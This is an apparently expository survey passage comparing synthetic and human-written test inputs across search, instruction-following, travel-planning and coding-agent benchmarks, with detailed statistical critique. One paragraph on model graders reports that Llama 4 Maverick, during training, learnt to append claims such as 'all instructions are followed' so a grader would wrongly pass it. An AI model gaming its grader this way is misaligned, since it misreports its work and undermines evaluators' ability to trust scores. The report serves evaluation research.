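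Professional assessors then discarded queries that made little sense or had too few or too many relevant passages. They kept 51 of 147 real queries, 18 of 49 from GPT-4 and 13 of 48 from T5, so the results apply to synthetic queries that people have screened. The organizers had also picked T5 queries to match earlier human queries in length and in the number of words shared with a relevant passage. The remaining T5 queries average 5.7 words, compared with 5.8 for the real ones and 10.7 for GPT-4's. Although similar in length, the T5 and real queries were again not equivalent, since the assessors found about 72 relevant passages per T5 query and 120 per real query.

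Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) compared the systems' scores on these 82 queries in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. Their main measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for relevant passages near the top of the first ten results. They report that all types of system tend to score higher on the synthetic queries. In their regression, a GPT-4 query raises the score by 0.059 when people labelled the passages. Craswell and colleagues, using the same queries and human labels, found only a slight rise on GPT-4's queries for GPT-based systems, and that T5's queries were harder than real ones for every type of system.

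Eighteen GPT-4 queries are too few to settle this, and the regression makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Its 5,740 observations are 82 queries times 35 systems times two sets of labels. The regression allows for some systems being better than others, but it accounts for differences between queries only through a few measured traits, such as length and estimated difficulty. If one GPT-4 query is easy for some other reason, 35 high scores count as 35 separate pieces of evidence. If scores vary from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference in means between GPT-4's 18 queries and the other 64 would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the effect, whereas the regression gives a standard error of 0.013.

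Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that GPT-based systems gain most from GPT-4's queries. They base this on scatter plots in which those systems often lie above the line of equal scores. Their regression checks whether GPT-4's labels favour GPT-based systems, but not whether its queries do. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same competition, used similar plots and found no clear favouritism. The data are compatible with a small advantage or none.

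The relevance labels are a separate source of bias. GPT-4 labels passages more generously than human assessors do, which inflates nearly every system's scores. In the 2025 regression, switching from human to GPT-4 labels raises NDCG@10 by 0.207 in the baseline case, though the size of the effect varies with the query and the passages. The evidence that GPT-4's labels favour GPT-based systems is mixed. These systems have a small but significant advantage on one measure and none on NDCG@10, and they did not rank higher in *SynDL* (2024), a larger collection with GPT-4 labels.

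Translation experiments provide better evidence that a model can do better on inputs it wrote itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, for which models have little training data. All three models then translated all the texts into English, and a separate scoring program ranked the translations from first to third. On average, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

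Part of the cause was repetitive writing, which the model that wrote it translated better than its competitors did. Choosing the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias for all three. With texts written in English, the bias from the inputs alone almost disappeared, which may be why it is hard to find in TREC's English queries. However, using a language the model handles well does not remove the bias when a model also does the grading. In a test with chatbot prompts, Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in both, as it did in Bemba. *Silencer* (2025) also documents self-bias in model-generated benchmarks and traces it to several causes.

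### Inflated scores and the order of systems

A developer who only has to choose between systems can tolerate inflated scores if the order is right. The usual measure of agreement between the two rankings is a rank correlation called Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of the $n$ systems. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on real and synthetic queries and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then with no ties

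$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} .$$

Identical rankings give 1, and a complete reversal gives −1.

Chroma, the company behind ChromaDB, published a comparison of this kind in *Generative Benchmarking*, by Hong, Troynikov and colleagues. They took queries from the technical support bot of Weights & Biases, a software company, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others from the company's documentation, with real queries as examples. They then tested four embedding models, using Recall@10, which works like Hit@5 but with the first ten results.

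| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | NDCG@10, real | NDCG@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |

The four systems form six pairs. On Recall@10, all six pairs have the same order on generated queries as on real ones, so $\tau = 1$. On NDCG@10, the bottom two systems swap places, so five pairs agree and one is reversed, which gives $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Every system scores higher on the generated queries than on the real ones. A developer using the generated queries would still have picked the right model on either measure, and would have done better than by trusting a popular public benchmark that ranks jina-embeddings-v3 above text-embedding-3-large.

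A vendor ran this experiment on one company's data, and comparing only four systems provides little evidence. Two random orderings of four systems agree perfectly one time in 24, and have a rank correlation of 0.67 or higher one time in six. Hong and colleagues play down the reversal because the two models' scores are close, but the scores are close only on the generated queries. On real queries the models are 5.9 points apart, more than the gap between second and third place. Hong and colleagues also excluded 133 of the 693 real queries they checked by hand because those queries had no matching document.

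The TREC data include many more systems. Craswell and colleagues report $\tau = 0.85$ between the rankings on real and synthetic queries, so about 45 of the 595 pairs were reversed. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, follows the search researcher Ellen Voorhees in treating two rankings as functionally equivalent when $\tau$ is at least 0.9 and noticeably different when it is below 0.8. The TREC figure falls between these thresholds. The wide range of systems in the competition, whose scores run from 0.24 to 0.70, also raises the figure. Almost any reasonable queries would rank the best of these systems above the worst, but developers usually have to choose between systems that are closer together.

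Agreement also depends on the labels. For the 31 systems that searched the whole collection, Rahmani and colleagues' 2024 analysis found $\tau = 0.82$ with human labels on the synthetic queries and 0.86 with GPT-4's labels. When they treated only the passage used to generate each query as relevant, $\tau$ fell to 0.16. Generated tests often use this shortcut because it needs no labelling. In a collection of 138 million passages, many others will answer the same query, and the shortcut penalises systems for returning them. It should do less harm in a small collection where only one page has the answer.

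*Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* reports lower agreement. With 27 search systems per language, the average $\tau$ over three measures ranged from 0.44 for one way of generating Japanese queries to 0.75 for one way of generating Chinese ones, so none reached 0.8. The Pearson correlation between the scores themselves was much higher. For one Japanese set it was 0.95, while $\tau$ was 0.45. A few very good or very bad systems can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the order of the rest is unreliable, so the researchers based their analysis on $\tau$.

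Which systems are compared matters as much as how many. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* found that generated questions ranked retrieval settings fairly well but were unreliable for ranking five language models that wrote the answers. Some correlations with the results on human questions were close to zero or negative. Two of the four datasets used real questions that people had asked a software company's assistants, so the disagreement was not only between two artificial tests. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and was also one of the five models, and the researchers suspect that the questions favoured its style. They also found the synthetic questions simpler and more specific than most of the human ones, which could explain the result too, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

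A high $\tau$ for one group of systems is therefore weak evidence about a different kind of system. Even if the Danish researchers' keyword queries had ranked embedding models perfectly, those queries would still have favoured HyDE over the cascade. A developer who adds a new kind of component needs to repeat the check on real queries with that component included.

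## Requirements made by rule, written by annotators and typed by users

Many systems have to meet conditions that come with a request, such as the length of a summary or the budget for a trip, whereas a search system only has to find the right page. Each of these conditions is a requirement, and an accurate, well-written response can still fail one. Test builders often generate requirements by rule because a short program can then check any number of responses with almost no extra work and get the same result every time. However, rules produce only requirements that someone thought of and knew how to check.

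### Requirements that a program can check

The best-known benchmark of this kind is IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, listed 25 types of requirement that code can verify, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden word or a ban on commas. They started from simple tasks and attached one to three requirements at random. They used a language model to help remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited the resulting 541 requests by hand.

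One request combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with the instruction "Use less than 487 words." The sample response is about ten words long, so the limit has no effect, and it is hard to see why anyone who wanted the answer would set it. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses requests from real chats, such as "write a 100 words summary explaining computer science, considering high school student". Here the length matters, and a program can count the words, though somebody has to decide whether 104 is close enough. Whether the summary suits a high-school student is a matter of judgement.

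Even simple rules sometimes misjudge a response. If a response must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, an exact match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues also report a loose score. They test eight versions of each response, with and without the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accept the response if any version passes. GPT-4 met every requirement in 76.9% of requests by the strict rule and in 79.3% by the loose one. The loose rule also makes errors, since removing a line can bring an overlong response under the length limit.

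Developers can also easily train models to follow a fixed list of rules. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models strongly overfit to the small set of checkable requirements in existing benchmarks. A model with a high score may therefore do poorly on other requirements, even ones that code can check.

### Travel requests from a generator and from people

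*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows a better comparison, because it tests the same agents on generated requests and on requests that people wrote, and uses code to check the plans for both. Each agent plans a trip of up to five days between two of ten Chinese cities, using a database of real trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. The figures below come from the latest version of the study, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

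For the generated requests, a program randomly chose the cities, the numbers of days and travellers, and some requirements, and a language model turned them into a request in Chinese. Easy requests have one extra requirement and Medium requests have three to five. The researchers checked the wording by hand and ran a search to make sure every request had at least one solution.

The Human-154 split contains 154 requests kept from a questionnaire that 250 students filled in for 1 yuan each. For Human-1000, a survey company collected requests at 6 yuan each over the following six months. The questionnaire told respondents which kinds of requirement the agent could handle, showed them an example, and asked for the cities, days and number of travellers in separate fields. Both splits are annotator-written rather than user-typed because respondents were filling in a survey, though some may have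 had a real trip in mind. The form also supplied basic facts that a traveller might forget to mention, but one family's request has five days in the form and "a week" in the text.

To check free-text wishes by program, the researchers wrote 35 small functions that return facts about a plan, such as the cost, type or starting time of an activity. Annotators combine these functions with arithmetic and logic. A limit of 1,000 yuan on meals becomes

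$$\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{meals}} \text{cost}(a) \le 1000 ,$$

which a fixed list of requirements with only a "total budget" could not express. GPT-4o drafted the checks for people's requests, five annotators revised them, and three of the benchmark's developers went through them all twice. The developers removed requests that they could not verify against the database.

Translating a request into a check can lose much of what the person meant. Two travellers mainly wanted to see some of Wuhan's historic areas and try the specialities that locals eat. The check for their request requires at least one attraction of the type "historic site" and at least one restaurant serving Hubei cuisine. An itinerary with one historic site, one Hubei restaurant and three days of shopping would pass.

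In the strongest agents in the study, a language model translates the request into checks and ranks the places to try. A search program has five minutes to build the itinerary, adding one activity at a time and backing up when it gets stuck. Agents in which the model did all the planning almost never produced a valid plan for any kind of request, so their scores can't be used to compare the splits.

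The table gives the percentage of requests for which the divided agent met every requirement and contradicted nothing in the database. In the columns headed "correct checks", the agent received the annotators' code instead of translating the request itself.

| Requests | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, correct checks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, correct checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (generated) | 52.6 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
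| Medium (generated) | 46.7 | 54.0 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| Human-154 (students) | 37.0 | 45.4 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| Human-1000 (survey respondents) | 23.3 | 31.6 | 11.3 | 12.8 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are both old by now, and newer models would probably score higher, but the comparison between splits is still informative. GPT-4o leads on the Easy requests by 24 out of 300, barely more than chance might produce. DeepSeek-V3 leads on both sets of requests from people, and its lead on Human-1000, the larger set, is 120 out of 1,000. A developer who chose by the Easy requests would have picked GPT-4o, which does half as well as DeepSeek-V3 on Human-1000.

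Part of the drop comes from the number of requirements. DeepSeek-V3 loses 5.9 points between Easy and Medium, which are both generated, another 9.7 between Medium and Human-154, and another 13.7 between the two sets that people wrote. The same researchers collected both human-written sets for the same task, so a score on "human" requests depends a good deal on which people wrote them and how the researchers screened them.

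### New kinds of requirement and misread text

The generator uses 15 types of requirement. Human-1000 contains 100 types, 85 of which are new. These include limits on a single kind of expense, a deadline for the traveller to be home, and either-or choices between places.

Shao and colleagues compared the structure of the models' checks with the annotators', ignoring place names. The models got 93% right when the generator had also used the structure, which was 16% of cases, but only 12% right when the structure was new. This comparison probably understates the models' accuracy, because it matches patterns of code, and two differently written checks can test the same thing. Sorted by complexity, DeepSeek-V3's results were a 64% match for checks built from one basic concept, 0% for two and 2% for three, a pattern that a real loss of ability would be unlikely to produce.

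Models also misread requests whose structure is familiar. "Local cuisine" means different food in Shanghai than in Beijing, and parents who say their children can't eat spicy food are ruling out Sichuan restaurants without naming them. To isolate this problem, the researchers gave models the correct check with the place or type left blank. DeepSeek-V3 filled in 94% of the blanks correctly when the answer was in the request and 76% when the model had to infer it. GPT-4o filled in 79% and 53% correctly. In Human-1000, 78% of the checks required this kind of inference.

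A third problem is missing requirements. When a model's code contains syntax errors, the agent sends it back for correction, and some models removed the errors by dropping requirements. GPT-4o produced about two fewer requirements per request than DeepSeek-V3.

These problems all arise in translation, so the columns with correct checks show their combined effect. Correct checks raise DeepSeek-V3's score by 21.4 points on Easy requests but by only about 8 on each set of human requests. With perfect translation, its drop from Easy to Human-1000 would have been 42.4 points instead of 29.3, and GPT-4o's would have barely changed, from 49.3 points to 49.8. The only drop that would have narrowed is GPT-4o's drop on Human-154, which would have gone from 32.7 points to 21.7. Shao and colleagues' figures show that translation explains little of the difference between generated and human requests,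 although they call it the primary bottleneck.

The search accounts for more of the gap. Even with correct checks, DeepSeek-V3's agent found no plan for 42% of the Human-154 requests, compared with 17% of the Easy ones. New types of requirement may still be responsible if they make valid plans rarer or harder to find in five minutes. Or some of the Human-154 requests may have no valid plan, since the researchers describe searching for solutions only for the generated requests. Giving the agent several hours on a sample of its failures would help distinguish slow searches from impossible requests.

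### Requirements from chats and from hired writers

WildIFEval comes closer to what users type. Lior and colleagues started from a million conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models. They took the first message of each conversation, removed those that were about coding, toxic or not in English, and had a language model judge whether each remaining message set requirements for a piece of text. They kept the 10% that the model was most certain about. GPT-4o then split each request into separate requirements. The dataset contains 7,523 requests, with an average of 3.25 requirements each.

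The most common requirements concern what the text should include, avoid or emphasise. Some depend on specialised knowledge, such as the spells in Dungeons & Dragons, and some of the longest lists are attempts to trick a model into writing something it shouldn't. These are real users' requests, but the filtering changed the mix found in the original chats, and little is known about who the users were.

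He, Li and colleagues (2025), who mostly work at Meta, commissioned the 1,645 conversations in *AdvancedIF* from a data company. The requests are annotator-written, like ChinaTravel's, although the researchers describe the hired writers as experts. Each writer also wrote a rubric, a list of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for the final response. One rubric, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, requires five to eight hikes, trail names in bold, italic and underlined type, and times in a set format. Much of that could appear in IFEval. The researchers kept only the requests on which a model had failed, which lowers scores regardless of what the requests are like.

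| | IFEval | WildIFEval | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the requests | Rules, then editing by hand | Chatbot users | Hired writers |
| Number of requests | 541 | 7,523 | 1,645 |
| Requirements per request | 1.5 | 3.25 | 6 to 10, depending on the category |
| Grader | Code | A language model | A language model |
| Selection | Illogical requests removed | The 10% most clearly setting requirements | Only requests that a model had failed |

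Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval and 51.4% on AdvancedIF. The two benchmarks also differ in task, grader, selection and number of requirements, so the gap between the scores does not measure the effect of replacing rule-made requests with human ones.

The number of requirements may be enough to explain most of this gap. Suppose that a model meets each requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then meets all $n$ of them with probability

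$$P(\text{all met}) = p^n .$$

The formula works well for GPT-4 on IFEval. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which still uses IFEval's kinds of rules, reports that 56.4% of IFEval's requests have one requirement, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual requirements, so the formula gives a predicted success rate of 76.4% on whole requests. The actual rate was 76.9%.

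Llama 4 Maverick's score on IFEval implies a $p$ of about 0.933. AdvancedIF's single-turn requests have 7.44 criteria on average, so the formula predicts a score of $0.933^{7.44}$, or 60%, and the model scored 60.7%. For the other two categories, which involve longer conversations or standing instructions from a developer, the formula predicts 66% and 51%, but the model scored 51.0% and 42.4%. The average prediction across the three categories is about 59%, so longer lists alone could account for roughly 31 of the 38.5 points. The calculation is rough because it uses average counts and assumes independence, and lenient grading could be hiding some real difficulty. Even so, it shows that the headline gap is weak evidence about individual requirements.

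Lior and colleagues' results partly support the independence assumption. They found that models met individual requirements about equally often in short and long lists, but met the whole list less often as it grew. The better models met every requirement in 70% to 75% of requests. Under the same formula, this implies that they met about 90% of individual requirements. Models had the most trouble with length requirements, which IFEval also covers.

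WildIFEval and IFEval rank models similarly, with a Kendall's $\tau$ above 0.82. This supports rule-made requirements less than it appears to, because WildIFEval's ranking agrees about as well with two exam-style tests that don't measure how well models follow requirements. The 14 models also range widely in ability, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and this raises the agreement, as it did for the TREC systems.

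### Function calls contributed by users

Software developers often need a model to call a function, for example to look up the weather for a given city and date. The response is then a line of code, which a program can check regardless of who wrote the request. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* parses the call so that the grader can compare its structure, and not just its text, with an acceptable call. The benchmark combines functions and prompts that experts curated with others that users contributed.

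BFCL's builders added the user-contributed "Live" part in August 2024, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2024), and keep it separate from the curated part. LLM Stats' *BFCL v2* describes the Live part as 2,251 items, with functions from companies and open-source projects and prompts in several languages. A model may therefore do worse on Live because of users' wording, because outsiders designed and described the functions, or because some prompts are in another language. To measure the effect of wording, the builders would have to write their own prompts for the contributed functions and run the same models on both versions.

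BFCL's overall score is a poor guide to performance on users' inputs. LLM Reference's *BFCL* reports that the Live and curated parts each make up 10% of the score in the current version, and most of the rest comes from longer tasks that take the model several steps. If two models were equal on everything else and one scored 20 points lower on Live, their overall scores would differ by 2 points. Developers who care about calls like those in Live should check that score separately.

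### Exact checks and uncertain graders

Most of what people want from a text has no definite form, so a language model usually does the grading. *AdvancedIF* (He et al.) compares its grader, o3-mini, with human graders. The agreement between them had an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Llama 4 Maverick, given the same grading instructions, scored 0.52. *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark that mixes requirements on format and meaning, also examines how the choice of grader changes models' scores.

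Grading errors matter more when a response must meet every requirement to pass. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 3% of the requirements that a response has met. A perfect response to a request with 1.5 requirements would fail about 5% of the time. With 7.4 requirements, it would fail about 20% of the time. Wrongly accepting unmet requirements lets bad responses pass, and the two kinds of error do not reliably cancel out. Lior and colleagues also report the share of individual requirements met, which is less sensitive to grading errors than the stricter score.

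A model grader is also easier to fool than a program that counts words. He et al. used model graders to train Llama 4 Maverick, and in early experiments the model learnt to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which led the grader to pass them wrongly. Retraining the grader and adding a criterion against such claims fixed the problem. The risk is smaller in ordinary testing, where the system isn't being trained against the grader, but it grows if developers keep adjusting a system to raise the same model-graded score.

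Exact checks can precisely measure the wrong thing. ChinaTravel's check for historic Wuhan makes no arithmetic mistakes but passes plans that the travellers would reject. Coding benchmarks have the opposite problem when hidden tests require details that a short request didn't specify. A narrow test can also miss real progress. The training that He and colleagues tried raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points but its score on IFEval by only 0.1. Some of the larger gain may be specific to AdvancedIF, because the same data company supplied the training requests, but the model also gained 2.9 points on a conversation benchmark built by other researchers.

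ChinaTravel avoided model graders by having people turn free-text requests into code. This was slow, and few annotators knew both the code and the database well enough to do it. The test also leaves out requests that nobody could turn into a check. Vague or subjective requests are the most likely to be left out, and travellers may well have many of them. A benchmark that excludes such requests should report how many and why, so that readers can tell what share of people's requests the score covers.

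Developers can use both code and a model to grade the response to a single request. In the computer science example, code can count the words and a model can judge whether the explanation suits a high-school student. Lior and colleagues had a language model grade both, although programs are good at counting words. *WildBench*, which uses 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations, gives its grading model a checklist written for each task. With a checklist, developers can easily see which items code could check instead. People should also grade a sample of the same responses on the items left to a model, because the model's grades may match theirs on the layout of a hiking guide but not on the tone of a condolence letter.

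## Coding agents given issue reports and developers' requests

Coding allows a cleaner experiment than comparing IFEval with AdvancedIF, because researchers can reword a request without changing the software or the tests. Kim and colleagues did this with tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two widely used benchmarks for coding agents.

To make a task, benchmark builders find an issue report (a description of a bug or a requested change, posted on a public software project's site) and the code change that resolved it. The agent gets the report and a copy of the project's repository from just before the change. Hidden tests then run on the agent's code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix, and others check that existing features still work. The agent solves the task only if its code passes all of them.

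People wrote these reports to get something done, but they addressed them to other people. A maintainer who has never met the reporter has to decide whether the fault is real and reproduce it on another machine, so many projects provide a form with fields for version numbers, steps to reproduce the fault and the expected result. A developer working with an agent has no form to fill in and can correct a misunderstanding a minute later.

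Some benchmarks remove ambiguity that an agent would meet in use, which makes their issue reports less like developers' requests. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unclear reports or unsuitable tests, which left 500. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, adds to each report a list of the requirements that the tests check. Both changes make an agent's failures easier to interpret.

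### What developers type first

The developers' requests come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs their conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting code. The collection held almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026, but Kim and colleagues used an early snapshot of 5,851. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a release almost the same size as that snapshot covered only 198 repositories, so a fairly small group of early adopters probably wrote most of the requests.

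Kim and colleagues took the first message of each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then discarded 871 of these, more than half, mostly because the developer had not written them. A language model had written 542, nearly all of them plans drafted by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and other tools had inserted text into 273. Discarding these messages is right for studying how developers write, but agents do receive them, and a plan drafted by an agent probably states the goal more fully than its user would. A test split meant to represent everything an agent receives would have to include them, and might show a smaller gap.

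GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of the remaining 718 requests and of 1,229 benchmark descriptions into fields based on the usual issue-report forms. Each request has a problem statement, which names the fault or the requested feature. The table shows how often the other main fields appear.

| Field | Developers' requests | Benchmark descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
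| Steps to reproduce the fault (bug fixes) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Software versions and environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (new features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The remaining field is for additional information, such as links and dates. The 88% of developers' requests and 7% of benchmark descriptions with little beyond the problem include those that add only this kind of information. The shares with nothing but a problem statement are 64.2% and 2.5%. *UserSWE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in logs from a commercial coding assistant, where 53% of 13,530 sessions that changed code opened with a clear symptom and no view of its cause.

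These requests are sparse, but some are long. They average 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks, a much smaller difference than the one in the fields. Some developers paste in long error messages or logs, and a few such requests can greatly raise the average. In *WebCraftBench* (2026), requests for web applications have a mean length of 601 characters, a median of 105 and a maximum of 37,903.

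### The same tasks with less information

To build their test, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 divide each benchmark description into the same fields without changing its text, then rewrite it as a casual instruction, leaving code, error messages and file names intact. They used only tasks whose descriptions had every field, though for 101 bug reports they filled in a missing environment from the test machine's settings. After quality checks, 192 bug fixes and 189 new features remained. Some rewritten requests contain only the problem and others include additional information, in about the same proportions as developers' requests. One request is "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

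Seven models attempted each version three times with the same simple agent software. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the drops in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Fall, bug fixes | Fall, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
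| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

All seven models did worse on the rewritten requests, by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. Bug fixes make up 59% of the developers' requests but half of the test, so weighting the results to match the developers' requests would raise the overall average drop from 6.4 points to 6.9. None of the models was among the strongest even when the study appeared, and a stronger model might be better at inferring what a developer left out.

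The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the fall. Kim and colleagues needed descriptions with every field, so each bug report in their test stated a desired behaviour that shortening could remove. About a quarter of the bug reports in the full benchmarks do not state one, so shortening those should do less harm.

The change in ranking is weak evidence. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but its new lead over Qwen3.7 Plus is 0.5 points, or about two tasks. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between these two models shifted by 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3), counting a task as solved if the model solved it in at least two of the three runs. By the average success rates in the table, the shift is only 1.5 points. They also chose this pair from 21 possible pairs and did not adjust the interval for that.

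Only two of the 21 pairs of models changed order, which gives a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.81, though the models' wide range of ability raises that figure. A developer choosing between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus would do better to compare prices, since MiMo cost 6.5 cents per rewritten task and Qwen cost 16.1 cents.

### Which omissions matter

Four of the models also attempted versions of the tasks with the fields removed one at a time. For bug fixes, removing the additional information, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered it by a further 8.0 points on average, a statistically significant fall for all four models. For new features, removing the motivation lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average. That average depends heavily on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points, while the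 falls for the other three could be chance. The success rate probably falls less for features because a feature request already describes what the software should do.

Tone made almost no difference when the rewritten request kept all its information. On average, scores did not change for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for features, and none of the eight comparisons was significant. Rewording lowered scores much more in the search experiments of *Out of Style*. A coding agent can open files and run commands to work out what a casual request refers to, whereas a search system can only match the query against its documents.

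This result also counts against memory as an explanation for the models' performance. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, notes in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce fixes from memory. If models did well on the original reports because they recognized the text, rewording the reports should have hurt their performance. The rewritten versions keep error messages and code, which might be enough to prompt a memory, but removing the code that reproduces a fault also did little harm.

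The requests are still a model's edits of issue reports, whereas developers choose what to leave out of their own requests. Someone who reports a crash rarely needs to add that the program should not crash, but someone who wants an unusual result has a reason to mention it. Kim and colleagues removed the desired behaviour whether or not it was obvious, so their 8-point loss may overstate what developers lose by leaving it out. Asking developers to write their own requests for the same 192 bugs, after seeing each fault but not the issue report, would show whether it does, and by how much.

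### Requirements in the tests but not in the request

One rewritten task reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing" and includes a warning about two entries for "mysql". The agent could keep the two spellings as separate terms or merge them into one. The hidden tests check for the behaviour the project's maintainers chose. An agent that makes the other choice fails, even though the developer who typed that sentence might have been satisfied with it.

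The problem may be worse in the tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Kim and colleagues merged that benchmark's list of requirements into the description before dividing it into fields. For a bug fix, a statement of what the software should do belongs in the desired behaviour field, so removing that field can remove the requirements that the tests check. Where the benchmark supplies the names of functions that the tests call, the agent still received them, so it did not fail just for choosing a different name.

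A simple calculation shows how much guessing could explain. Let $s$ be the success rate on bug fixes when the request states the desired behaviour. Suppose that in a share $q$ of the tasks, leaving it out forces the agent to pick between two equally reasonable behaviours, only one of which passes the tests. The success rate then becomes

$$s\left(1 - \frac{q}{2}\right).$$

The four models solved about 54% of the bug fixes when the request gave only the problem and the desired behaviour. Guessing alone would therefore account for the whole 8-point fall if $q = 2 \times 8/54$, or about 0.3, meaning that three bugs in ten were ambiguous in this way. In that case, the agents' programming would be no worse than before. Nobody has counted the ambiguous tasks, but developers could do so by judging the failed solutions against the shorter request instead of the tests.

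Hidden tests misjudge solutions even without this difficulty. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, had a strong model judge 150 solutions to 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The official tests rejected 32.5% of the solutions the model judged correct and accepted 40% of those it judged wrong. The model's judgements contain errors too, but the disagreement is large compared with a 6-point fall.

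People who build benchmarks from developers' sessions often have no existing tests to use. In the benchmark that Lu and colleagues made from SWE-chat, 58% of the developers' code changes had not touched a test file, so a model had to write the tests. They examined 30 tasks where a trial solution had led them to revise these tests. The original tests rejected 68% of one agent's correct solutions, often because they required details of the developer's own code. Revision cut that to 34%, but the share of incorrect solutions that passed rose from 8% to 24%.

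### Requests that unfold over a session

Kim and colleagues' test allows only one message, so the developer cannot report a wrong result and an unsure agent cannot ask a question. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after roughly 46% of prompts, while Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. If the agents in Kim and colleagues' test had asked as rarely as Claude Code did in those sessions, letting them ask would have helped little, but corrections from the user might have helped a lot. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) lets agents ask questions by having a simulated user discuss tasks from SWE-bench Verified with them.

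Lu and colleagues found that in 87.6% of their tasks, at least one of the developer's requirements came from a message after the first. They also had a model write task descriptions from different amounts of the conversation and checked each description against a list of everything the developer had asked for. For work done in a single session, descriptions based on the first message covered 49% of the requirements, and those based on the whole conversation covered 78%. For work spread over several sessions, descriptions based on the first message covered 26%, and those based on all the sessions covered 75%.

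Their benchmark gives agents the description based on everything, which averages 374 words. Using this description makes the tests fairer but turns a conversation back into a written specification. Even with it, the best combination of model and agent software they tried solved 39.3% of the tasks at the first attempt.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), Slinko, Golubev and Titov of JetBrains studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used the coding agent in the company's programming tools. Half of the sessions consisted of one message, so a single-message test matches the form of many of them. Lu and colleagues' higher figure for later requirements comes from sessions that produced at least 100 lines of code changes. First messages in the JetBrains sessions averaged 31 words, far less than the 1,427 characters in the SWE-chat sample.

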